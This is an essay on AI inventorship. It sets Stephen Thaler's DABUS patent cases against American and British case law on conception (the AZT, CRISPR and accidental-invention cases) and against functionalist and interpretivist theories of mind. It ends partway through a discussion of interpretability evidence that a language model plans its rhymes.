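# Can machines conceive ideas? The mental act in inventorship, theories of mind, and the AI inventor cases

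## The question, and the machine that brought it to court

In patent law, an inventor is the person who came up with an invention, as distinct from whoever paid for it, built it or owns the rights to it. American courts treat this as a mental act, which they call conception. While everyone assumed that only humans invent, courts had little reason to ask what kind of mind conception requires. Stephen Thaler, an AI developer from Missouri, gave them a reason when he sought patents on two inventions that he said a machine had conceived.

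Thaler filed two patent applications at the UK Intellectual Property Office in 2018, one for a food or drink container on 17 October and one for an emergency light beacon on 7 November. On the forms he declared that he was not the inventor. The following July he named the inventor as DABUS, a neural network system he had built and owned, and in August his patent attorney added that the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS". *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (Kitchin, 2023), the UK Supreme Court's judgment on the two applications, sets out this history. The filings were test cases from the start. The Artificial Inventor Project, the website of Thaler's legal team, lists 18 jurisdictions that received a combined version. South Africa granted a patent with DABUS as inventor, but most of the other offices and courts that have ruled require the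 inventor to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

The inventions are modest. The US application for the container, *Food Container*, describes a wall with a fractal profile, whose bumps carry smaller bumps of similar shape, like a cauliflower. The wall has the same thickness throughout, so each pit on the outside forms a bulge on the inside. Pits on one container fit the bulges on the next, so a pack of bottles can hold together without a plastic ring or sleeve until somebody squeezes them apart. The rough surface is also easier to grip and lets heat in and out faster.

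The beacon is a lamp with an odd rhythm. The Government of Canada's *Food Container and Devices and Methods for Attracting Enhanced Attention* (2020), the public record of the combined application (it gives the inventor as "UNKNOWN"), contains the formula. A processor generates a random walk, a line that wanders up or down by equal steps, one step every 300 milliseconds. Each time the line crosses a set threshold, the lamp pulses. The fractal dimension of the pulse train is

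D = ln(number of crossings) / ln(number of intervals),

and the application sets D at about one half, which makes the number of crossings roughly the square root of the number of intervals. In 30 seconds there are 100 intervals and so about ten pulses; in two minutes there are 400 intervals and only about twenty. A lamp that pulsed in every interval would have a dimension of one. The pulses therefore come irregularly, with gaps, and the theory is that neither a human brain nor a machine-vision system can learn to anticipate them, so both keep noticing the light.

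Both applications passed the UK office's preliminary examination, which looks at whether an invention is new, useful and non-obvious. An invention is non-obvious, or involves an inventive step, if it would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field, regardless of how the inventor thought. So the dispute was not about whether the container and the beacon met these requirements.

### What a patent gives, and to whom

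A patent is a temporary monopoly that lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in exchange for a public explanation of how to put it into practice. Numbered sentences at the end of the document, called claims, define what the monopoly covers. Claim 1 of the container application covers a flexible, generally cylindrical fractal wall that lets containers couple and uncouple. Claim 9 narrows this to a wall made of flexible food, for which the description suggests pasta, dough or licorice. Under US law, inventorship depends on who conceived the subject of each claim.

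Under the UK Patents Act 1977 the inventor gets two things, the primary right to the patent and a right to have the patent mention him or her by name. Either can go. Ownership often passes to an employer, and an inventor may, with the office's consent, give up the mention. But everybody else's right to the patent has to run back through the inventor, which is the main reason an application must name one. A company that applies has to indicate how the right travelled from the inventor to itself. The name also goes on the public record, where somebody who thinks it is the wrong name can challenge it. (A few countries, Israel and Austria among them, do not ask for an inventor at all.)

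Under this arrangement, Thaler signed the deed transferring the beacon from DABUS to himself twice, once as the recipient and once on behalf of the machine. He also acknowledged receipt of the payment on the machine's behalf, since DABUS had no legal capacity to receive any. *Appendix* (Abbott and Neri, 2022), the documents that Thaler's lawyers put before the US appeals court, includes the deed.

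Thaler could have avoided the dispute by naming himself as the inventor. *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (Tappin, 2025), a later English High Court judgment, quotes the patent office's barrister, who told the Supreme Court that the office would have raised no objection in that case because it does not check whether the named person is really the inventor. Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception and that a false statement could expose him to criminal penalties in the United States.

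### How DABUS works, on Thaler's account

DABUS stands for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". Justice Beach described it in detail in the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021). He ruled in Thaler's favour, but a larger bench of the same court later reversed the judgment. Beach took the description from Thaler and signalled this by repeatedly using the word "apparently".

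An artificial neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts those strengths. Thaler's earlier machines paired two such networks. Random disturbances to one network's connections made it produce new patterns. The other network scored those patterns for novelty or usefulness and increased or decreased the disturbances based on the scores. DABUS extends this design to many networks running in parallel, each representing a concept in words or images. For example, the network for money learned from the examples "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital".

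Training began with a person presenting basic concepts. The networks linked up in pairs and threes, then in longer chains. Later, the system generated its own combinations, and a person approved or rejected them. Thaler then let it run freely.

In the free-running phase, random disturbances to the links between networks break up old chains and form new ones. The system compares each chain with earlier ones and marks the unfamiliar ones as novel. Most novel chains would be useless, so certain networks, fixed in advance, serve as "hot buttons" that represent outcomes that matter, such as pleasure, the judgment's example. When a novel chain includes a hot button, the system withdraws the disturbances, which lets the chain settle and strengthens it as a memory. A further "witness" network records the chains that reached hot buttons and, given some context, can report them in words. As a hypothetical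 example, a chain might run from "bottle" through "fractal" and "interlock" to "convenience" and then "pleasure". DABUS would keep this chain if it had not occurred before.

Thaler based his argument in his statement to the patent offices on this mechanism. He wrote that DABUS had only general training in the field, that nobody built it to solve any particular problem, and that it identified the novelty and importance of its idea before any person did. If a human student had received the same training, he argued, the student would be the inventor, not the teacher.

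Beach accepted, for the purposes of the case, that DABUS does more than generate a range of solutions and filter them. But he considered it only "semi-autonomous", and people appear at several points in his description. Somebody approved or rejected its early combinations, and the hot buttons were in place before it ran freely. Its final output is in what Thaler calls "pidgin language", which is quite different from nine numbered claims about a container wall.

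The beacon gives a more specific reason for caution. Its distinguishing feature is its rhythm. To explain that rhythm, the application cites papers by Thaler, DABUS's owner, dated from 1997 to 2017, to support the view that original ideas arise in the brain at about four hertz with a fractal dimension of about one half. The two numbers central to the claim therefore come from Thaler's own research. This does not show that he thought of the beacon, because DABUS may have supplied the step from a theory about the rhythm of thought to a lamp. Establishing what the machine added would require examining the training data and the raw output.

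Kitchin stresses that nobody ever investigated whether DABUS in fact created the inventions; the British courts simply assumed that it had. The US patent office likewise stated that it had not determined who or what created the beacon. In a conversation covered in IPWatchdog's *AI Inventorship* (2023), Thaler still held that DABUS was the sole inventor and that the people who built or trained it were not inventors.

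DABUS also looks unusual compared with the machines that now raise the same question in industry. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes AI agents that produce patentable results in fields such as drug discovery and chip design. The kind of agent now common runs on a large language model, a single big network that has learned to predict text. A person gives it a goal in words, and it plans, searches, runs code, reads the results and tries again. So a person usually picks the problem, which Thaler says nobody did for DABUS. But such an agent can also set out its result in full sentences, give reasons why it should work and respond to objections, which looks much more like having an idea than a chain of linked concepts does.

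### Four questions that tend to run together

"Did the machine invent it?" can mean at least four things.

- **Causation:** did the machine produce the result, and how much did people contribute before and after?
- **Ideas:** did the machine have an idea of what it produced? Wind and water can carve a perfectly good arch without having any idea of an arch.
- **Credit:** does the machine deserve recognition for the result?
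- **Legal status:** can the machine hold a position that the law defines, such as inventor or owner of a patent?

An ordinary case shows how far the answers can differ. An engineer at a bottling firm thinks up an interlocking bottle in the course of her normal duties, and a computer-controlled mould produces the first one. The mould makes the bottle without having the idea for it. The engineer has the idea, deserves the credit and is named as the inventor, but under the UK Act the invention belongs to her employer. The firm can therefore hold the patent, though it cannot be the inventor. If the engineer had instead copied the design from a colleague's notebook, she would have the same idea in her head, in every detail, but would deserve no credit for it.

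People arguing over DABUS often shift from one question to another. When the University of Surrey announced the applications, Ryan Abbott, the law professor who leads Thaler's legal team, said that the AI had "functionally fulfilled the conceptual act" behind inventorship (Butler, 2019, *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence*). That is a claim about ideas, but his evidence for it was mostly about causation. The US patent office shifted from ideas to legal status. It noted that the terms "mind" and "mental act" appear in the case law and concluded that an inventor must be a natural person, without arguing about what machines can or cannot do.

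In his statement, Thaler answers yes on causation and ideas, and asks for the machine to have the status of inventor. But he denies that machines can own patents, and he does not ask for inventor status for the machine's sake, since machines "have no interest in being acknowledged". He argues that it is unfair to human inventors if other people can take credit for a computer's work, because this makes the human inventors' achievements look smaller. Judges have also kept some of these questions apart. Kitchin wrote that DABUS "created or generated" technical advances, and avoided "devised" and "invented" so as not to prejudge whether it was an inventor. Beach thought it a fallacy to infer that a machine cannot invent from the fact that it cannot own.

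Two labels that recur in this debate depend on whether a human conceived the invention, rather than whether a machine did. An invention is AI-assisted if, on the applicant's account, a human conceived it with the help of AI, and AI-generated if no human did. Thaler presented both of his inventions as AI-generated. Two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, he filed a form naming himself as inventor on a later application for the same inventions, but he still maintained in the accompanying text that DABUS had conceived them.

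### Ideas, feelings and two theories of mind

Beach declined to discuss functionalism and similar topics, which he said "can be left to others". But answering whether a machine can have an idea requires discussing them, and also distinguishing two things people mean by "mind".

An idea of an interlocking bottle, like a belief or an intention, is a contentful state, meaning a mental state that is about something. Philosophers call such states "intentional", a technical term that does not mean "on purpose".

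Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Beliefs seem able to exist without it, at least in some cases. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, though presumably the belief doesn't feel like anything at the time. It is much less clear whether conceiving an invention can also happen without felt experience. The word "sentience" in DABUS's name doesn't help to settle this, and neither does a network labelled "pleasure", because a programmer can attach that label to anything.

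Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other states, whatever it is made of. A functionalist could therefore accept that DABUS has an idea, even though it runs on a computer, if one of its chains plays the role that an idea plays in a human inventor, for example by guiding what the system goes on to do with the design.

Interpretivism is the view that a system has the mental states that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. An interpretivist would ask whether everything DABUS does makes more sense as the behaviour of a thinker with ideas about bottles or as a random search that keeps whatever reaches a hot button.

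## What patent law means by conceiving an invention

American patent law still relies on a definition of conception from an 1890 treatise by William Robinson, a law professor at Yale. Robinson wrote that an inventor conceives an invention by mentally forming "a definite and permanent idea" of it. The idea has to cover the whole working invention as people will later use it. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals adopted this wording in *Townsend v. Smith* (1929), where it described conception as the whole of the mental part of inventing. The Federal Circuit, which replaced that court and hears patent appeals nationwide, quoted Robinson again in *Hybritech v. Monoclonal Antibodies* (1986). The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) repeats the definition for patent examiners.

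Courts needed a definition of conception largely because they had to date ideas. Under the old US rules, a patent went to the first inventor even if someone else applied first. The winner was normally whoever first reduced the invention to practice, which means making it work or describing it in a patent application fully enough for a skilled person to do so. But a rival who finished later could still win by proving an earlier conception and steady work afterwards. Since 2013, the filing date has decided who gets the patent, and Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another* notes that contests over who invented first are becoming rare. Conception still determines which members of a team are inventors, and a patent that leaves one out may be invalid.

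In these two kinds of dispute, the judges were trying to work out when a chemist had an idea or which of two chemists had it, and nobody questioned whether the people involved had minds.

### An untested AIDS drug

The leading modern case is the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), about AZT, the first drug that US regulators approved for treating HIV. Scientists identified HIV as the cause of AIDS in mid-1984, and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began screening compounds against two mouse viruses of the same general type. On 29 October Janet Rideout, one of its scientists, picked AZT, an already known compound, for the screen. It worked against both viruses at low concentrations, and by 6 February 1985 the company had a draft patent application on using AZT to treat people with HIV. The draft gave the compound's structure and explained how to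 turn it into a medicine, what dose to give and how to give it.

Nobody at the company yet knew whether AZT had any effect on HIV. On 4 February it had sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In mid-February his colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya ran their group's test, which used live HIV and a line of human immune cells, and found the compound exceptionally active. Broder phoned the company with the result on 20 February, and the company filed its patent application in Britain on 16 March.

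Years later, Barr Laboratories and Novopharm wanted to sell generic AZT. They argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors. This mattered to Barr because the government had licensed it whatever rights those scientists held. The argument was reasonable, since HIV research in early 1985 was highly unpredictable and data from mouse viruses might mean little for humans. On their view, a person in that position has only a hope, which becomes a definite idea when an experiment gives some reason to believe it.

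The Federal Circuit rejected this argument for five of the six patents. It held that an inventor's belief that the invention will work, and the reasons for choosing it, are "irrelevant to conception". The company's scientists had thought of using a particular drug for a particular disease, in enough detail that a skilled person could follow the draft. Finding out that the drug worked was part of reduction to practice, so it did not matter how well the mouse tests predicted the result. The court relied on *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), where the inventor's "reasons or lack of reasons" for including a compound made no difference, provided that he had thought of the claimed method in definite terms. The US Supreme Court had also held, in *Diamond Rubber v. Consolidated Rubber Tire* (1911), that an inventor need not understand the scientific principles behind the invention.

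One part of the ruling is a little awkward, because conception is complete only when ordinary skill is enough to put the idea into practice, yet the court accepted that only Broder, Mitsuya and very few others could interpret those HIV tests. The court reasoned that the tests only confirmed what the draft already described. Without the NIH's cell line, a skilled chemist could still have made the capsules and a doctor could have given them to patients, although that would have been reckless. So rare skill and hard work don't make somebody an inventor if the idea was already complete.

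The sixth patent covered a method of using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. NIH scientists saw this rise in the first patient study and told the company in July 1985. The trial judge had ruled that the company's scientists conceived this method too, because the rise was an obvious consequence of stopping the virus. The Federal Circuit disagreed. It held that the scientists must have "actually had in their minds" the idea, and that it didn't matter whether a skilled person could have thought of it. No document recorded them saying that AZT would raise the count. The draft mentioned that HIV destroys T-cells, and the study plan called for doctors to monitor them. But Broder testified that nobody then knew whether T-cells could recover, and an earlier drug, suramin, had acted against the virus without any apparent recovery. The court sent the question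 back for further proceedings.

Judge Lourie dissented on this point. He compared the majority's view to saying that treating pain with aspirin and triggering aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism are separate inventions. The comparison fits AZT, since apparently nobody could treat an HIV patient with it without also raising the T-cell count. But the majority assumed, as the parties had, that the sixth patent covered a separate invention, and its reasoning holds on that assumption. Somebody can know all the facts that point to an idea without having the idea, just as a database can hold everything needed for a conclusion that nobody has drawn.

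### Ideas that an experiment has to finish

An idea can also be too vague to count as conception. In *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), which the Federal Circuit discussed in the AZT case, two parties each claimed to have been first to think of using certain known compounds as insecticides. For one of the compounds, neither party had a particular insect or a method of application in mind until someone ran successful tests, so the court found no conception before then. The hypothetical DABUS chain from "bottle" to "convenience" would have the same problem, unless something else in the machine specified the shape of the wall.

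*Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) went further in a dispute over the human gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Edward Fritsch, a scientist at Genetics Institute, had a strategy for finding the gene with short DNA probes before Fu-Kuen Lin of Amgen found it. The court held that Fritsch's strategy was not a conception of the gene, because he knew what the gene did but not its sequence or anything else that would have distinguished it from other DNA. Several companies, including Amgen and Genetics Institute, had also tried and failed to find it. In cases like this, an inventor cannot establish conception until the experiment succeeds. Lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice.

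AZT was different because chemists already knew its structure and how to make it. For a chemical compound, conception includes knowing both.

Fritsch had thoughts about the erythropoietin gene, and these were contentful states in the philosophers' sense. But they picked the gene out only by its function, much as "whoever stole the bicycle" picks out a thief the speaker couldn't identify. Conception therefore takes more than a mental state that is about the invention. Even if a theory of mind allows machines to have ideas, anyone claiming that a machine conceived an invention would still have to show that its ideas were detailed enough.

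### CRISPR and the idea that kept changing

The dispute over CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, tested how much inventors can doubt and adjust an idea and still count as having conceived the invention. The tool comes from a bacterial immune defence. A protein called Cas9 cuts DNA, and a piece of RNA guides it to the right spot. A team led by Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, and Emmanuelle Charpentier joined two natural RNAs into a single guide and used it to cut DNA in a test tube. The dispute was over who first conceived a single-guide version that works in eukaryotic cells, such as those of animals and plants, which have a nucleus.

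Martin Jinek, a member of the Berkeley team, sketched the system in his notebook on 1 March 2012, with the label "target DNA in mammalian cell". The team presented the system publicly that June. Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, learned of it on 26 June, and by 5 October he had submitted a paper reporting success in eukaryotic cells. The Berkeley team spent the same months testing the system in fish embryos and human cells, with mostly negative or unclear results, and first got repeatable results at the end of October.

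To win, the Berkeley side had to prove that it had conceived the invention before 5 October. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's tribunal, ruled in 2022 that it had not, mainly because the scientists' emails were full of disappointment and doubt. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc* (2025), holding that the Board had in effect required the scientists to know that their system would work, which is part of reduction to practice. Doubts count against conception only if they lead inventors to change the substance of their original idea. The Board also had to consider whether someone of ordinary skill could have built a working system from the notebook, taking into account evidence that five outside laboratories had reported success by the end of 2012.

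Even so, the Broad Institute won again in the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Decision on Priority* (2026), dated 26 March. The judges used many of the same emails, but this time treated them as evidence that the team was still deciding what its system was. In July Jinek had complained of "too many parameters to optimize". On 11 October he wanted to look at alternatives to the "first-generation RNA design", and on 24 October Doudna suggested preparing other versions of Cas9. The Berkeley side replied that it had never stopped using its original RNA design and that the variations were details the claims didn't mention. The Board answered that the claims required a system able to cut DNA in a eukaryotic cell, so anything necessary for that was part of the idea. The other laboratories' success did not help Berkeley either, because the judges thought those laboratories had better than ordinary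 skill, according to Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP* (2026).

Kevin Noonan, a patent lawyer, was not persuaded. In *The Decision on Priority* (2026), he points out that Zhang's laboratory had expressed the same frustration before it heard about the single guide RNA, and that every laboratory that succeeded used one. He thinks the Board was applying, without saying so, the rule from cases like *Amgen* that only a successful experiment could complete the idea, and he expected another appeal.

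The decision has another weakness. The judges reasoned that seven months of diligent work is hard to reconcile with an idea that needed only ordinary skill to finish. But a party that finishes second must prove diligence to win, and this reasoning turns that proof into evidence against its claim of conception. The more specific evidence that Doudna and Jinek were proposing new RNA designs in October carries more weight.

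Law professor Jacob Sherkow objects to the 2025 appeal ruling from the other direction in *A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (2025). He argues that conception concerns the inventor's brain and reduction to practice the inventor's hands, so whether other laboratories got the system working is not evidence of what was in Jinek's head on 1 March. He is right about whether Jinek had the idea, but the definition also requires the idea to be complete enough for a person of ordinary skill to carry out, and how other people fared with the same idea is good evidence of that. Courts call both questions conception, which makes them easy to confuse.

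Sherkow's argument is stronger on an older case, *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001). Hitzeman had claimed yeast that makes a virus protein and assembles it into particles, which yeast had never done before. The court called this no more than "a hope, or wish". The Federal Circuit distinguished CRISPR because Hitzeman had claimed the result of a biological process, whereas the CRISPR claims described a system that functions in cells. Sherkow calls the distinction "hopelessly confusing", and it is hard to see why cutting DNA inside a cell is a function while assembling particles inside a cell is a result. The standard applied in *Hitzeman* is easier to defend, because the court considered what a skilled person could reasonably have predicted rather than how confident the inventor was.

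### Inventing something by accident

A person can make something before anybody has an idea of it. In *Heard v. Burton* (1964), a chemist had made a catalyst containing a particular form of alumina, an oxide of aluminium, without recognising that the form was there, so he could not claim to have invented it then. *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), about a new crystalline form of the antibiotic ampicillin, states the general rule that if one person makes something by accident without appreciating it, meaning without recognising that it is new, a later person who is the first to recognise it can still get the patent.

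The standard is not especially high. The court in *Silvestri* required an inventor to recognise that he had a new form of the substance, but not to think of it in the words of the patent claim. *Invitrogen v. Clontech* (2005) applied the rule to an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, modified so that it no longer tended to break down the RNA. Researchers at Columbia University had made such enzymes early on, and the parties disputed when the researchers understood that the enzymes had the claimed features. The Federal Circuit held that making the enzyme was not enough without that understanding.

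The CRISPR record contains a possible example. On 8 August 2012 a scientist working with the Berkeley team tested the system on zebrafish, and about one embryo in thirty developed without eyes, the expected result of successful editing. A colleague passed this on as "potentially good news". A slide from later that month included a warning that the mutations might have another cause. The team may well have had an edited fish, but in 2022 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board did not accept the experiment as a reduction to practice.

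Under the AZT ruling, an inventor needn't believe that an invention will work, yet the appreciation rule requires somebody who has already made one to recognise what it is. The two rules are compatible because they apply to different orders of events. The AZT scientists began with an idea of exactly what they were proposing and lacked only proof. The chemist in *Heard* began with a catalyst, and until he recognised the special form of alumina, he had no idea of it to believe in or doubt. So appreciation is arguably the ordinary requirement of having the idea, applied to cases where the object came first. This bears directly on a machine that produces thousands of candidate designs, one of which happens to be good.

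### Proof of what was in a mind

Courts do not accept an inventor's word alone as proof of conception, because nobody can inspect a past idea and inventors have a financial interest in what they remember. They require corroborating evidence, preferably a document from the time that would enable a skilled person to make the invention. An inventor who cannot describe the invention with particularity cannot prove possession of a complete mental picture of it.

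The document is only evidence of conception, however. The Federal Circuit said of the AZT draft that conception "occurs in the inventors' minds, not on paper". In *Bosies v. Benedict* (1994), a non-inventor testified about how he had understood a chemical formula in an inventor's notebook. The notebook and testimony did not prove that the inventor had conceived the compound, because a reader may understand a formula differently from the person who wrote it.

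Lourie and the AZT majority disagreed about how much later events can prove. The majority thought a successful experiment can corroborate a conception, and repeated failures can show that the idea was incomplete. Lourie replied that an idea that doesn't work is still an idea, and that corroboration must establish when the mental act happened. His version is tidier, but courts rarely have a direct record of whether an idea was settled, and what the inventors did next is often the best evidence available, as the CRISPR decisions show.

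### Why a company cannot invent

In *University of Utah v. Max-Planck* (2013), the Federal Circuit reasoned that because conception is a mental act, inventors "must be natural persons and cannot be corporations or sovereigns". The University of Utah had sued to add one of its professors, Brenda Bass, as an inventor on patents for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. The patents' owners included the University of Massachusetts. Both universities belong to state governments, and only the US Supreme Court can hear a lawsuit between two states, so the Federal Circuit had to decide whether this was one. It held that it was not, partly because states, which cannot be inventors, have no sovereign interest in who invented something.

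The patent office later relied on this sentence against DABUS. *Creation vs. Conception* (2020), an article from the patent law firm Oblon, reports that the office acknowledged that the precedents it cited concerned states and companies, and that Thaler argued the judges had never considered machines. He was right about the context. The argument is that a company cannot conceive because conceiving is mental, which assumes without saying so that a company has no mind of its own. People disagree about whether the same is true of a machine.

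Companies also differ from machines in that a rule against corporate inventors still leaves a human inventor, because some employee normally had the idea for an invention made in a company's laboratory. An AI-generated invention has no human inventor, by the applicant's own account.

### The British "actual deviser"

The UK Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention and does not mention a mind. In *Yeda Research v Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (2007), Lord Hoffmann said this means the natural person who "came up with the inventive concept". The inventive concept is the core of the invention, not the full list of features in its claims. Hoffmann added that contributing to a claim is not enough, because claims often include features that everybody in the field already knew.

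The difference could matter for Thaler's container. Claim 9 adds a wall made from flexible food. If a colleague had thought of that, an American court might count the colleague as an inventor of claim 9. A British court would first consider whether the edible wall was part of the inventive concept or just an obvious variation.

British judges also separate the idea from the testing. In *IDA v University of Southampton* (2006), a professor was working on insect traps that used electrically charged powder when an outsider suggested magnetic powder instead. The professor tried it and it worked. The Court of Appeal held that the outsider was the sole inventor, although he had done none of the experiments. The result resembles the AZT ruling, but British courts reached it without the American requirement of a definite and permanent idea. They have had less need for that requirement because priority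 under the 1977 Act depends on filing dates.

### Inventive step is a different test

Whether an invention qualifies for a patent does not depend on the inventor's thought process. The US Supreme Court had suggested otherwise in *Cuno Engineering v. Automatic Devices* (1941), a case about a car's cigarette lighter with a thermostat, when it wrote that a new device must reveal "the flash of creative genius". Congress dropped this test in the Patent Act of 1952, which provides that the way somebody made an invention cannot count against its patentability, even if it took years of trial and error.

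The sixth AZT patent shows that conception and obviousness are separate tests. The patent office had found its method obvious in light of the company's other AZT patents, but the Federal Circuit held that this was irrelevant to whether the company's scientists had conceived it. An invention may also be far from obvious although nobody has conceived it, as with a new crystal that lies unrecognised at the bottom of a flask.

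Thaler used the 1952 change in his lawsuit against the US patent office. Oblon reports his argument that patent rights should not depend on how an invention comes about, and therefore not on whether an AI can "think" or is conscious. This is coherent as a proposal for changing the law but weak as a reading of existing law, because Congress removed the inventor's mental process only from the test for what deserves a patent and left it in the test for who the inventor is. *Silvestri* and *Invitrogen*, decided decades after 1952, both still require appreciation.

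### What conception requires

The American cases support seven requirements for conception, leaving aside the rule that an inventor must be human. Under these cases, an inventor need not be confident that the invention will work, have good reasons for trying it, or understand why it works.

1. Somebody actually has the idea. It is not enough that known facts imply it or that a skilled person could have thought of it. This is about a mind.
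2. The idea includes every feature of the claimed invention. This is about content.
3. The idea is a particular solution, and more than a goal or a research plan. This is about content.
4. The idea is settled, so that later work carries it out without changing it in substance. This is partly about a mind, because the same idea has to persist and guide what its holder does, but courts judge it from notebooks, emails and experiments.
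5. The idea is complete enough that a person of ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research. This is about content, and the inventor's own skill is not the measure.
6. The holder appreciates the idea, which in accidental cases means recognising that the thing is new and has the features that matter. This is about a mind.
7. Something besides the inventor's own word supports the claim to have had the idea. This is only about evidence.

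## Functionalism: an idea is defined by what it does

Three of the seven requirements for conception concern a mind: somebody has to have the idea, keep it settled while it guides later work, and appreciate it. Functionalists hold that having an idea means being in a state that does a certain job. They can therefore check fairly directly whether a machine could meet these requirements, by describing the job and then looking for a state that does it.

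### Three versions of functionalism

Hilary Putnam proposed in *Minds and Machines* (1960) and later papers that mental states are defined by what they do, like the states of a turnstile that opens after two coins. After one coin, the turnstile enters a new state, which counts as "one coin paid" only because the next coin will open the gate. The mechanism could be gears or a chip. A table can describe such a system by listing, for each state and input, what the system does and which state it enters next. On this view, two creatures with the same table have the same mental states, even if one has a brain and the other has circuits.

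The turnstile is a poor model of a person in one respect, because it is in only one state at a time, while a person has thousands of beliefs at once. Defining mental states by a table also makes them too hard to share, because on a strict reading two people whose tables differ anywhere cannot have any belief in common.

David Lewis avoided both problems in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). He imagined a detective who announces that X, Y and Z committed a murder and explains what each did, without knowing who they are. The story defines X, Y and Z by their parts in the plot. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to have done those things, then they are X, Y and Z. Lewis treated mental words the same way. He proposed collecting the commonplaces about beliefs, desires and pains, replacing each mental word with a variable, and saying that there are states that cause and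 affect one another in those ways. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence. It contains no mental words, so it can define belief and desire together without circularity. Since some commonplaces may be false, Lewis also accepted states that nearly fit the description.

Psychofunctionalists take the roles from experimental psychology instead of common sense. Their definition of memory might include how quickly people forget and how many items they can keep in mind. This is a much harder standard for a machine to meet.

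### The role of an idea for an invention

The patent cases supply most of the commonplaces that Lewis's method needs. A system S conceives an invention X if S is in some state i that fits most of the following:

- i arises from S working on a problem or noticing something unexpected, and not from copying X from somebody who already had the idea.
- i specifies a particular solution with every claimed feature, in enough detail for a person of ordinary skill to carry it out (requirements 2, 3 and 5).
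- i lets S describe X and guides how S builds or tests it, without changing in substance along the way (requirement 4).
- Given a goal that X would serve, i tends to make S pursue X or suggest it to others.
- Given S's beliefs about what already exists, i leads S to treat X as new and to recognise a working example of it (requirement 6).

Requirement 1, that somebody actually has the idea, is then met whenever some state fills this role. Requirement 7 is left out because corroboration is evidence of the state, not part of it. The list also omits confidence and an understanding of why the invention works, since the AZT ruling and *Diamond Rubber* require neither.

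The functionalist argument now has three premises:

1. To conceive an invention is to be in a state that fills this role.
2. A state of a machine could fill it.
3. States of some existing machines do fill it.

It follows that some existing machines conceive inventions, whether or not the law lets anybody name them as inventors.

The case law partly supports premise 1. Judges identify conception by what the inventor could describe and what remained to be done, not by what having the idea felt like. But the inventors in those cases were human, so the judges had no reason to ask whether conception required anything more. Most people who reject the premise think it also requires consciousness or understanding. John Searle used his Chinese room to argue that a system could behave as if it understood without understanding anything. Anyone who accepts premise 1 will find premise 2 hard to reject,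 because nothing on the list obviously needs a brain. The remaining premise, premise 3, is a claim about particular machines.

### Beliefs and goals in language agents

The role involves goals and beliefs, so a machine with neither could not fill it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider in *AI Wellbeing* whether language agents have them. These agents combine a large language model with files of observations, plans and goals.

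Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent started with a short backstory and stored its experiences as English sentences. The language model GPT-3.5 scored these memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day. One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in the party plan.

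Whether this agent wanted a party depends on what wanting is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories:

| Theory | What a belief or desire is | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | A tendency to act and think in certain ways | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same, plus a tendency to have certain experiences | Borderline at most, if they are not conscious |
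| Interpretivism | Whatever state makes the best sense of the behaviour | Yes |
| Representationalism | An internal representation with the right content and effects | Yes |
| Putnam's functionalism | A state in the system's table | Possibly |
| Lewis's functionalism | A state that fits the everyday commonplaces | Yes, fairly directly |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that fits the science of human cognition | Perhaps not |

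Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's verdict on representationalism seems too quick. They point out that the agent's files contain English sentences, which have meanings and affect what the agent does. The same is true of a shopping list, but nobody thinks the list has desires. It affects what a shopper buys because the shopper understands it. In a language agent, the language model reads the files, so the verdict depends heavily on whether the model's own internal states mean anything.

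Lin (2026) is more sceptical in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Lin accepts that these models have rich internal representations and can use information appropriately across many tasks, but denies that they have unified beliefs or intentions. A chatbot's fluent use of "I" makes it look like a single subject with stable goals, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's own reports of having had an idea. Still, Lin would allow words like "belief" for "carefully specified functional roles", and Lewis's method is a way to specify them. Conceiving one invention also takes much less unity than having a personality, because only a few beliefs and a goal have to stay coherent until the work is done.

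### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone cannot show whether an idea guided a model's text or the model worked out what to say one word at a time. Interpretability researchers try to find out by measuring and changing the network's internal activity.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activity that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were present before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern at that point, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a word in this way made the model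 end its line with that word about 70% of the time.

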